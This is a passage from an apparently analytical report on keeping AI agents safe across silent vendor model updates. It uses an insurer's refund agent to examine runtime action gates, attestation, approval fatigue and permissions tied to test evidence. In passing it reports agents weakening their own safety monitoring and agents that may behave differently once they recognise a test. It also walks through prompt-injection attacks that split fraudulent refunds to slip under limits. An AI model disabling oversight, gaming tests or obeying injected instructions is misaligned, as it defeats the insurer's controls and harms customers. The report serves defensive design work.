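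Part of that improvement came from stopping work, which cut the average number of tasks carried out from 24 to about 12. Violations per task fell less, from 0.50 to 0.31. The monitor also needs prompt and trustworthy records of harm. If the insurer learns of a leak only when a customer complains weeks later, it can't stop the agent in time.

### Continuous testing by governments

Each buyer that retests a model repeats others' work, so a shared programme could save money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes one for the US Defense Department. The department would test models before buying them and again in use, and keep the results in a central repository where staff could compare successive versions. A specialist military AI team would run test attacks, using classified threats and unusual cases that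 vendors can't easily reproduce.

The memo proposes paying for this by adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research. Some of the money could come from $500 million set aside for AI in the military's combatant commands, and Congress could provide the rest if that wasn't enough. The memo would also require vendors to take part in testing the products they offer, but it doesn't specify who would pay their costs.

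The budget looks small for continuous testing. By the memo's estimate, benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions of dollars. At $1 million each, the extra $10 million would cover ten models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 15 general-purpose models between September 1 and November 18, 2026. The money would also have to pay for new staff and simulated environments. Smaller tests limited to what changed would make the money go further, as would testing only the models the department uses.

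Government institutes already test some models. The GPT-5.5 card includes evaluations by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. These evaluations cover dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, so a buyer still has to find out whether a new version leaks customer data through the buyer's own tools. A public programme could help by maintaining a set of strong attacks, some of them secret, that approved testers can run on a buyer's agent.

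The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that experts haven't agreed how often to retest a model in use, and asks the Defense Department to study the question. With a fixed quarterly schedule, Opus 4.8 could have gone untested for weeks after its release, so at least some tests should start whenever a vendor announces a new version.

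## Checking each action before it takes effect

A three-week test shows how one version of a model behaved, and the vendor may replace that version soon afterwards. The insurer can also limit what its agent is able to do, whichever model runs it. The case for doing so rests on three premises:

- An agent causes harm through its actions, such as sending an email or paying out money.
- Those actions pass through systems that the buyer controls, such as its payment system.
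- A rule about actions gives the same answer whichever model proposed the action.

If all three are true, a control at the point of action (after an agent proposes an action and before the action takes effect) keeps working when the vendor changes the model, even if the buyer doesn't notice the change.

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that even a well-behaved model needs limits, because a company may give an agent more authority than it intended. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) compares agents to doctors in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence.

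All three premises have exceptions, which determine how much retesting a buyer can safely skip.

### From a proposed action to a decision

Suppose the insurer buys a second agent, which refunds customers who have overpaid their premiums. The insurer puts a gate with two components between the agent and the payment system. The policy decision point judges whether the rules allow a refund, and the policy enforcement point lets the refund through or blocks it. Each refund takes five steps:

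1. The enforcement point intercepts the agent's request.
2. It checks which agent sent the request and which person the agent is acting for.
3. The decision point compares the action and its parameters (here, the amount and the receiving account) with the insurer's rules.
4. The enforcement point makes the payment, refuses it or holds it until a person decides.
5. The gate logs the request, the decision and the rule that applied.

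An agent shouldn't be able to choose its own identity. In the system Oswal and Cadeddu built, the platform observes facts that a running program can't choose, such as where it runs, and issues a credential that expires within minutes. If a company lets an agent use an employee's password instead, it can't tell from its logs whether the agent or the employee made a payment.

The gate also needs to check whom the agent is acting for, so that nobody gains authority by going through an agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) limits an agent to the permissions that everyone in the chain of delegation holds. If the refund agent may pay up to $200, it can refund up to $200 when acting for a manager with a $500 limit, but only up to $100 when acting for a trainee with a $100 limit.

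Most of the risk is in an action's parameters. A network rule that lets the agent reach the payment system doesn't limit whom it pays or how much. The gate should also refuse any action that no rule covers, because a new model may try actions the old one never did. Oswal and Cadeddu's system records the names of these actions so that an administrator can decide whether to add rules for them. It also checks a kill switch on every request, so an administrator can stop a running agent at its next action.

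The gate has to run outside the agent. Oswal and Cadeddu consider checks inside the agent's software the most common and weakest approach, partly because the same team changes the agent and the checks in the same release. OpenAI reported in October that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026), which is a good reason to keep enforcement out of an agent's reach. The insurer should also give the payment credentials to the gate, not the agent, so that an agent that skips the gate can't pay anyone.

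### A refund agent before and after an update

The insurer lets the agent refund at most $200 at a time and $2,000 a day. On Monday, the agent runs on the model the insurer tested. Overnight, the vendor replaces that model with one that is easier to trick. On Tuesday, an attacker posing as a customer persuades the agent to try to refund $5,000. When the gate blocks the refund, the agent tries to pay the money in refunds of $200.

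| Day and model | Proposed refund | Already refunded that day | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, old model | $150 | $1,100 | Allow |
| Tuesday, new model | $5,000 | $1,250 | Deny, over $200 |
| Tuesday, new model | $200 | $1,250 | Allow |
| Tuesday, new model | $200 | $1,450 | Allow |
| Tuesday, new model | $200 | $1,650 | Allow |
| Tuesday, new model | $200 | $1,850 | Deny, total would be $2,050 |

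The attacker gets $600. With only the limit per refund, 25 refunds of $200 would have paid out the full $5,000.

The same rules worked on both days, and the insurer didn't need to know about the new model. But the rules only cap the loss. On Tuesday, the old model might have lost nothing, while an attacker who wrote early in the morning could have taken $2,000 from the new one. If nobody noticed for five days, the loss could reach $10,000. The attack would also use up the daily total, so the gate would refuse most legitimate refunds for the rest of the day. The insurer should set limits that keep the loss bearable even with the worst model the vendor might serve, since the next model may not behave like the one it tested.

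The $2,000 daily limit works only if the gate keeps one running total for all copies of the agent. Ten copies with separate totals could pay out $20,000 in a day. The gate also has to add each refund to the total before releasing the money. Otherwise, it could check two $150 requests that arrive together against the same total of $1,850 and approve both, bringing the total to $2,150.

### Two designs for the gate

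The gate in this example intercepts tool calls and judges them by what they contain and what the agent has done before. It can tell that a refund is for $150 but not whether the customer overpaid. Salfeld-Nebgen proposes a design for a few high-stakes actions, called institutional attestation, in which independent systems confirm such facts. One example is an agent that wants to release new code to a company's live servers:

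1. The agent declares what it wants to do. The gate issues a random identifier for this one action and lists the evidence it requires.
2. The agent contacts three services: one that tests the code, one that records reviews and one that scans for security weaknesses. Each service signs a statement of its findings that includes the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent passes the statements to the gate, which checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times and confirms that no statement is missing.
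4. The gate applies a fixed rule. The code must have passed its tests, for example, and at least two reviewers must have approved it. If the evidence meets the rule, the gate releases the code or gives the agent permission for that action alone.

The agent collects the evidence but can't forge it, because it doesn't have the services' signing keys. It also can't reuse evidence from an earlier release, because the identifier would be wrong.

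For the refund agent, the insurer's billing system could confirm that a customer is $150 in credit. If the attacker had not overpaid, this check would have stopped all of Tuesday's fraudulent refunds, including the three within the limits.

| | Interception of tool calls | Institutional attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | All calls that reach the gate | A few that the buyer designates |
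| Question for a refund | Is the amount within the limits? | Does the billing system confirm an overpayment? |
| Source of the facts | The request and the gate's own records | Independent systems that sign statements |
| Main weakness | A false request can look normal | A service can sign a false statement |
| Evidence so far | Benchmark results | A design and a proof of concept |

Attested facts can also go out of date. A customer could receive a refund by another route after the billing system signs its statement, so the statement should expire quickly. Salfeld-Nebgen thinks the delay and engineering work may be too much for routine operations, and suggests combining the two designs. The insurer could check every refund against its limits and require attestation only for large claim payments.

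In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026), the gate keeps a certificate for each action as evidence about its decision. The certificate records what the agent proposed and assumed, who authorised the action, whether a person reviewed it and what happened. It also records facts about the destination, such as whether a file went to a public site or a personal account. "Proof" here means evidence that a reviewer can replay and check. The certificate has the same format for agents from different vendors, so the insurer could keep comparable records if it changed vendors.

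### Measured results

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) come closest to testing whether rules still work after the model changes. Their software turns a written policy into rules that a gate applies without calling a model. They tested the same rules on agents running two unrelated open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Llama 3.3 70B. The tests included a benchmark that simulates an airline's customer service and another, AgentDojo, that attacks agents with prompt injections.

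| Measure | Model | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to airline records that broke the policy | Gemma | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Changes to airline records that broke the policy | Llama | 86.9% | 7.1% |
| Successful attacks on a banking agent | Gemma | 46.5% | 0% |
| Successful attacks on a banking agent | Llama | 44.1% | 0% |

With the gate in place, the banking agents still tried to carry out the attacker's instruction in 42.4% of trials with Gemma and 40.7% with Llama, but the gate blocked every attempt that involved the attacker's account or password. The 7.1% is less certain because it represents two of only 28 changes, and the true rate could be as high as about 23%.

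The choice of model still affected what the agents did within the rules. Some hidden instructions led the agents to pay people who were already in the account's transaction history, which the policy allowed. This happened in 2.8% of trials with Gemma and 7.9% with Llama. The payments came to $710 with Gemma and $41,250 with Llama, including four instalments of $10,000. A cap on total daily payments would have limited these losses, but none of the banking rules set one.

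Both models are much weaker than the best commercial ones, which resist most of these attacks without a gate. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), attacks in an outside evaluation succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average without added safeguards. A gate would therefore stop fewer attacks on those models, but it would still protect against an update that makes a model easier to trick, as the update from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 did for agents that control a screen.

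Yu and colleagues also measured how many ordinary tasks the Gemma agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Type of work | Tasks completed without the gate | Tasks completed with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Messaging in Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses in travel and banking could be due to chance, but those in office work and messaging are clear. The rules mostly let an agent act only on people, addresses and files the user has named. Messaging agents often have to act on something they have just read, such as a link in a colleague's post, and the gate can't distinguish that link from one an attacker planted. The insurer's claims agent works from incoming emails, so these rules would be a poor fit. Letting it reply only to the email address on the customer's policy would probably work better.

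A gate can also improve an agent's work. Adding one raised the share of airline tasks that a Llama agent completed correctly from 22.8% to 46.8%. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar effect and explains that a blocked action can't corrupt records the agent needs later. Agents also do better when a refusal comes with a reason. In *SecureClaw* (2026), helping the agent recover after a refusal raised the share of tasks completed by 16 percentage points on one benchmark and 27 on another, without letting more attacks through.

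Checking an action seems to add little delay if no model takes part. Yu and colleagues' gate needed about three microseconds per decision, and their simulated airline conversations took 21.3 seconds with it and 20.1 without. When they used a language model to judge each change instead, conversations took 74% longer than with the gate. SecureClaw's ordinary policy lookup took roughly 13 to 32 milliseconds, while a model typically needs 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond.

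These results come from benchmarks. Yu and colleagues work for a company and have not released their software. There is less evidence for the other systems. Salfeld-Nebgen reports no measurements. Oswal and Cadeddu have a few private pilots and state that their paper is not an evaluation. Tallam timed the part of the system that makes decisions but did not test it with a live agent. Wang's system sorted all 96 test cases correctly, sending 29.2% to a person and blocking 25%, but the test cases are not public.

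### Actions that never reach the gate

The insurer controls its payment system, so it can route every refund through its gate. It has much less control over the claims agent, which runs on the maker's servers. If the agent searches the web or saves a customer's details to its memory there, the insurer's gate receives no request. The gate also can't control what a tool's supplier does after receiving an approved call, so the insurer still has to check for changed tools.

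Wang distinguishes software that lets a gate stop an agent's action before it happens from software that only reports the action afterward. On a hosted platform, the vendor may forward some events and keep control of others. Across Wang's test cases, which mixed several kinds of software, the certificates contained only about half of the expected records. Before signing a contract, the insurer should ask which of the agent's actions it can stop and which it can only read about later.

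Staff can also set up agents that the security team doesn't know about, and those agents won't send their actions to the gate for approval. Oswal and Cadeddu have written software to search for such agents but have not connected it to their running system. If only the gate has the payment credentials, an unknown agent still can't issue refunds. But the gate can't stop an employee from pasting customer data into a personal chatbot account.

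A gate may also stop working without anyone noticing. One of Oswal and Cadeddu's components, meant to verify the log, checked nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. The insurer could send the gate a forbidden test request every day and raise an alarm if the gate allows it. If the gate goes down completely, all refunds should stop until someone repairs it, so the gate has to be as reliable as the most important work it controls.

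### Harm through text alone

An agent can cause harm without making a forbidden call. When Yu and colleagues' travel agent ran on Gemma, five attacks succeeded. Four of them only required the agent to recommend a particular hotel to the user, so the gate had no tool call to refuse. The insurer's claims agent could tell a customer that a policy covers flood damage when it doesn't.

The claims agent needs a tool to send its reply, so the gate can check each email before it goes out. The gate can easily confirm the recipient but not the meaning of the text. In one test with Llama, the travel agent emailed a user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the rules allowed it.

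Fixed rules can catch some of these leaks. For example, the gate could block a reply that contains another customer's policy number. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) handle questions of meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, by having a language model answer a narrow yes-or-no question. The answer may change if that model is updated, so the insurer would have to retest the check after an update. For advice to customers, the insurer still needs the behaviour tests and staff review it used before it had a gate.

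### Permitted steps that add up to harm

An agent that has permission to read confidential files and send emails can leak the files. Tallam argues that a gate can't prevent this if it checks each request separately. The gate has to record that the agent has read something confidential and then block the agent from sending anything outside the company. The rule on the refund agent's daily total is a simple example of a check that depends on earlier actions.

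Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, supports more detailed rules. In their example, a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. If the gate checks only which tools the agent uses, the agent can pay any amount to anyone. Under Sapien's rules, the agent must first read the list of transactions, and can then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in last week's entries. A separate model writes the rules for each task using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker can't influence it through an email or web page.

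The researchers then assumed that an attacker had taken full control of the agent and checked whether the rules left any way to carry out each attack. The rules blocked 93% to 95% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 62% to 85% of those in Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. A simple list of allowed tools stopped about half as many attacks in Toolathlon. Agents running on four different models completed nearly as many tasks with the rules as without them.

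A gate that relies on a model to write its rules is only partly independent of model updates, because a new model may write looser rules. The insurer can avoid this by writing the refund agent's rules itself, since that agent does only one job. Rules for general-purpose assistants are harder to write because a suitable rule depends on what the user has asked for.

Even rules that take earlier actions into account can miss an attack spread over several days or agents. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that attestation can't prevent an agent from splitting a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate, and suggests that people review unusual patterns.

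### Rules that are wrong

A gate that checks each action also enforces any errors in its rules. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn written policies into rules, automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones because they could not work as written. One retail rule blocked every tool until the agent had confirmed the customer's identity, but the agent needed two of those tools to confirm it.

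That rule would have stopped all work, so somebody would soon have noticed. A rule that never blocks anything is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed. In an earlier set of rules, several checked a field called "recipient", but the email tool's field was called "recipients". The gate refused nothing under those rules, and attacks got through. The same could happen if a supplier renamed a field in a tool that already worked with the gate. A rule about actions can therefore keep working after the model changes but fail after a tool changes, unless the gate refuses calls whose format has changed.

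Rules can also rely on records that an attacker has altered. Under Yu and colleagues' banking rules, anyone in the transaction history counts as trusted, so an attacker might become trusted by sending the victim a small payment. The researchers pointed out this weakness but did not test it.

Buyers can find some mistakes in new rules by testing them on records of past work before turning them on. In a telecoms test, this showed that one rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests from tasks the agent had completed successfully. Staff can also read the rules, since the airline policy produced only ten, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. If the insurer corrects a rule, the next model update won't undo the correction.

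### People who approve too many requests

The gate can hold a risky action for a person to review, but this helps only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

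A controlled study by Anthropic gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A drop that large is hard to dismiss, although testers might have been more careful with their own files than in the test environment, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making auto mode the default.

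Other research suggests why people approve so many requests. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that requests often show a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. Some users turn the requests off because they would otherwise get hundreds per session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of automation can weaken the skills people need to supervise it.

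The insurer should therefore send people as few requests as possible. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area that keeps it from damaging anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that this cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, though the sandbox protects the company only if somebody has set it up correctly. People also seem to read whole plans more carefully than single commands, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests.

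For refunds, the gate could approve amounts up to $200 automatically and hold larger ones for a supervisor. The request should show the customer's name, the amount and the overpayment recorded in the billing system, so the supervisor can judge it without opening another program. The gate must then make exactly the payment the supervisor approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs.

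The insurer could also let a model review the larger refunds, as auto mode does for commands. Auto mode did far better than the testers but still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A vendor's update can change the reviewing model, so the insurer would have to retest it after each update. The $2,000 daily total would apply whichever model reviewed the refunds.

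## Withdrawing permissions when the tested system changes

The refund agent's limits apply whichever model runs, so the insurer has to set them for the worst model its vendor might serve, which makes them tighter than necessary for a well-tested model. Several proposals from 2026 would instead tie an agent's limits to its test results. The agent would keep a permission only while the evidence that justified it still applies to the running system. If the vendor replaces the model, the limit enforced by the gate would fall at once and rise again when the new model passes its tests.

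### Authentic evidence and applicable evidence

Suppose the insurer has a signed report that its agent resisted 294 of 300 attack emails, and the vendor then replaces the model. The report is unaltered and still accurate about the test, but the tested model no longer handles the refunds.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates these two properties. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and has not expired. It is applicable if the conditions it assumes hold now. In Shajari's main example, an agent that trades shares, one evaluation counts only while the agent runs model M1, market conditions are no worse than "elevated", and the market data is at most 30 seconds old. The evidence that counts at time t is

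E* = {e in E : Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X)},

where E is all the evidence on file and X is the current state of the agent and its surroundings.

A signature or hash can show that a report is authentic, but not that it describes the current model. An expiry date doesn't solve this, because a report valid for a year can stop applying the next day if the model changes. A report that no longer applies can become useful again, for example if the vendor brings back the old model.

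### How the permissions follow the evidence

Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), Shajari's design, works as follows:

1. The agent's owner sets a ceiling, the most the agent may ever do. No test result can raise it.
2. Evidence supports claims, such as "this agent resists instructions hidden in emails".
3. A dependency record links each permission to the claims behind it, each claim to its evidence, and each piece of evidence to the conditions it assumes.
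4. The owner's policy sets what the agent may do, within the ceiling, depending on which claims currently have support.
5. When something changes, the software follows the links from the changed item, rechecks the evidence that depends on it and recalculates the permissions.
6. If the permissions change, a counter advances. Each approved action carries the counter's value at the time of approval, and the gate refuses any action whose number is out of date.

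In Shajari's example, the software approves a trade under state 41 and puts it in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit and raises the state counter to 42. When the trade reaches the front of the queue, the gate blocks it, although nobody has edited the policy. The agent can request approval again under the new limit.

Under this design, an agent doesn't automatically gain authority when an update makes it more capable. The old tests may no longer apply to the updated agent, and its permissions can shrink until someone tests it again.

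### A model update that cuts the refund limit

The insurer could keep its current limits of $200 per refund and $2,000 a day as the maximum, and its policy might allow those amounts only while the claim about resisting attacks has support. Without that support, the policy might lower the limits to $50 per refund and $200 a day and have a supervisor decide on anything larger.

| Time | Event | Limit per refund | State |
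|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 5 p.m. | The gate approves a $150 refund for the overnight payment run | $200 | 41 |
| Monday, 11 p.m. | The vendor replaces the model, and the insurer's software registers the change | $50 | 42 |
| Tuesday, 1 a.m. | The gate refuses the queued refund and sends it to a supervisor | $50 | 42 |
| Three weeks later | The new model passes its retest | $200 | 43 |

Under the reduced limits, an attacker could take at most $1,000 in five days without a supervisor's approval, compared with $10,000 under the old limits.

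The refusal on Tuesday was probably unnecessary, because the model that proposed the refund was the tested one. ACCA's prototype keeps one counter for all of an agent's permissions, so a change to any of them cancels every pending approval. If the vendor had gone back to the old model on Tuesday, the old report would have applied again and the limit would have returned to $200, but the counter would still have moved to 43 and Monday's approval would have stayed void.

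The counter misses changes that affect one action but not the agent's general permissions. Shajari describes an $8,000 trade that needs clearance from the compliance department. If the department withdraws its clearance, neither the agent's $10,000 limit nor the counter changes. Shajari proposes a second counter for such cases, but the prototype doesn't include it.

Permissions can also change between the gate's last check and the payment. To close this gap, the payment system has to compare the numbers in the same transaction that makes the payment. The insurer could build this into its own payment system but would have a harder time persuading a bank to do it.

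### Tests in one simulated trading setting

Shajari tested ACCA on an open-source trading program connected to a simulated broker.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent tries a kind of trade the owner has not allowed | The gate refuses |
| A different model replaces the tested one | Permissions shrink |
| The market enters conditions the tests did not cover, then returns to normal | The order limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stops, then both permissions return |
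| Two owners with different policies lose the same evidence | One policy allows $1,000 and no live trading, the other $5,000 with live trading |
| Somebody changes the dashboard's colour theme | Nothing changes |
| The agent presents an approval from state 1 during state 2 | The gate refuses, and no order reaches the broker |

These results show that the software follows its own rules. Shajari wrote both the rules and the scenarios and fed the changes directly to the software, so the tests don't measure how often it would miss a real change. The cut and recovery of permissions in the third row followed a change in the market, not a model update. Shajari reports that permissions shrank after the model was replaced, but not by how much, and there was no retest to restore them. The tests therefore don't cover the full sequence in the refund example.

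Shajari also does not compare the method with a simpler system that reruns its rules whenever it is notified of a change, and acknowledges this. Shajari discloses two pending Canadian patent applications on related methods.

### Approvals that lapse when the facts change

An approval can also go out of date while the agent stays the same. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance claims agent that needs a senior employee's approval only for payouts of $5,000 or more. The agent approves a $4,800 payout by itself. Before the money goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which is above the agent's limit.

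Their software records everything the approval relied on, including the amount, the evidence, the policy version and the approver's authority. If any of these changes before the payment, the approval lapses and the software decides again. Changing the amount back to $4,800 would not revive the old approval. The insurer could use this together with ACCA, because a new estimate affects only one claim, while a new model affects everything the agent does.

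Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 cases they had written themselves, 27 with a fault and 15 without. They compared their software with a version that decides once and never rechecks.

| Measure | Decides once | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals found to be no longer valid, out of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Affected actions held before they took effect | 0 | 14 |
| Affected actions compensated afterwards | 0 | 1 |
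| Actions that took effect although the final facts ruled them out, out of 23 | 15 | 1 |
| Actions sent to a person, out of 43 | 5 | 14 |
| Faultless cases held unnecessarily, out of 15 | 0 | 1 |

The score of 15 to 0 is weak evidence of how much better rechecking is than existing products, because the researchers built the comparator so that it couldn't recheck. They point out that a simple check of the amount just before payment would also have caught the $7,200 estimate. The action that needed compensation was valid when the software released it, but the facts changed before it took effect. ACCA's gate has the same gap between release and effect.

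Rechecking raised the share of actions sent to a person from 12% to 33%, which may be the more useful result, though a real claims department could see a very different increase. The replay used scripts instead of a live agent, so it didn't test a model update. Two of the four authors give email addresses at runctrl.ai, a name that matches the subject of their paper, so they may have a commercial interest in this kind of software.

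### Contracts, certificates and drift

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a "runtime assurance contract", a set of rules for software, not a legal agreement. The agent may act only if it passes every mandatory check, and an unknown result counts as a failure. Good results on other checks can't make up for a failure. Some products instead add up weighted risk scores. In one vendor's introductory example, the software quarantines a message when the total reaches 0.6. An 85% likelihood that a message is asking for login details adds only 0.38, so the message gets through if nothing else looks suspicious.

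Under Zabolotnii's rules, a person's approval also lapses if the model or another component, the policy, the context, the input or the output changes before the agent acts. If a check requires human review and no qualified person is available before the deadline, the action waits or stops. This would suit the insurer's reduced limits, which send more refunds to supervisors when the insurer trusts the agent least.

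Zabolotnii tested the checks on constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. A scoring rule with the example weights let through 56 of 63 faulty changes. After Zabolotnii tuned the rule with hindsight, it matched the mandatory checks in every case. Another company's model then wrote 124 new cases without access to the rules. Both methods let through 35 of the 79 faulty changes in these cases because no detector covered those faults.

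*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes recording the approval in a signed certificate that regulators, insurers and customers can look up. The certificate covers one use of an AI system in one jurisdiction, has an expiry date, and includes a hash that ties it to the evidence behind the decision. The issuer can suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, a change in the law or drift in the model's behaviour.

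The hash proves that nobody has swapped the evidence, but somebody still has to tell the issuer that the model has changed. Revoking a certificate is also more drastic than cutting a payment limit, so an issuer might hesitate to revoke a hospital's certificate over a model update that is probably harmless. However, Saparning's scheme also allows approval with conditions, such as a mandatory human veto.

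*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a "transition envelope" to define the changes a permission can survive, and a separate, fixed ceiling to limit all the agent's permissions. If a change falls outside the envelope, the permission can lapse even though the requested action is below the ceiling. Shajari considers this the closest design to ACCA. The design also resembles the FDA's change control plans, which list acceptable updates in advance.

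Researchers, AI developers and government institutes from 13 countries have adopted a broader version of the same idea in ten principles for managing agents, which came out of their meeting in Singapore in May 2026. One principle, runtime assurance, is that an agent should keep the properties its testers confirmed, even as its memory, inputs and surroundings change. It calls for monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports, and for saved copies of the agent's memory so that operators can restore an earlier state. The principle doesn't set out how to calculate a new payment limit, but it draws attention to memory, which can change an agent's behaviour without a vendor update. The insurer's dependency record should therefore cover what the agent has stored as well as which model it runs.

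### Changes that nobody detects

All these designs need someone or something to report a change. If the vendor replaces the refund agent's model without reporting it, the old report still appears to apply, the counter stays at 41 and the limit stays at $200. The insurer therefore still needs a ceiling it can afford, because changes may be reported late or not at all. If the insurer registered the change two days late, the attacker in the refund example could take $2,000 on each of the first two days and $200 on each of the next three, or $4,600 in total.

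Vendors' notices, tool fingerprints and tests of model identity can all signal a change, but a sensitive hourly test can raise hundreds of false alarms a year. If each alarm lowered the agent's limit until a three-week retest was complete, the agent would almost never have its full permissions. The insurer could instead lower the limit immediately and restore it within hours if a second, stricter test found no difference.

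An attacker might cause false alarms on purpose, feeding the monitor signs of trouble so that the agent keeps losing its permissions and pending work. Shajari calls this an authority-denial attack. The insurer could require more than one sign before it acts on odd behaviour, but still cut permissions at once if a tool's signature fails.

Passing a retest doesn't prove that the agent will behave the same way in real use, either. Shajari acknowledges that an agent able to recognise a test may behave differently afterwards. An outside attacker could likewise wait until the insurer restores the limit before acting. Shajari suggests that permissions may need to fall faster than they rise. The insurer could therefore raise the limit from $50 to $100 after the fixed tests, and to $200 only after the trial on real work, though Shajari's experiments didn't test gradual increases.

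### Keeping the dependency record accurate

When a component changes, ACCA rechecks only what the dependency record links to it. If the insurer's record links the attack tests to the model but not to the system prompt, the $200 limit stays in place when the prompt changes. Some dependencies are easy to miss, such as the supporting library that altered some MCP tools' error messages.

The insurer could avoid this by treating every recorded change as relevant, but it would then cancel more approvals unnecessarily. Bhadane and colleagues compared this approach with using a list of relevant dependencies on five extra cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events. Treating everything as relevant caused 74 repeat decisions and five unnecessary cancellations, while the list caused none. Both approaches found all 15 outdated approvals in the main set of cases. But the researchers had written both the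 cases and the list, so they knew which events mattered. A buyer that doesn't know how its vendor's product works should start with a broad list and remove items only when it has evidence that they don't matter.

Somebody also has to update the record whenever the product gains a tool or a new kind of test is added. Shajari hasn't shown that this takes less work than keeping a plain list of events that should trigger a review. The insurer has one agent with a few permissions, so a plain list may be enough. Much of the information would have to come from the agent's maker, which knows when it changes the system prompt.

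### Updates that arrive faster than retests

If each update reduces the agent's limits until a retest is complete, the share of time the agent spends under reduced limits is the length of the retest divided by the time between updates, up to 100%.

| Gap between updates | Retest | Share of time under reduced limits |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 21 days | 100% |
| 14 days | 3 days | 21% |
| 69 days, as between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | 21 days | 30% |

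A buyer in the first row would never fully use its agent. Its staff would probably press for looser rules, or send so many refunds to supervisors that the supervisors stopped reading them.

Parallel access largely solves this for announced updates. The insurer can keep using the old model, with its full permissions, until the new one passes, provided the vendor keeps the old model available for the whole retest. The reduced limits would then apply only after silent changes and forced switches. At the 2025 rate of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, a three-week retest after each change would reduce the agent's limits for about 18 days a year.

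Shajari also allows old evidence to remain valid if its stated scope covers the change. For example, the insurer could decide in advance that its attack tests still apply after an update that only makes the model faster. It shouldn't rely on the vendor's description to decide whether an update qualifies, because an update can have effects the vendor didn't intend, as OpenAI's o4-mini snapshot seems to have had. A safer rule would keep the $200 limit only if the updated agent also passed a short set of attack tests on the day of the change.
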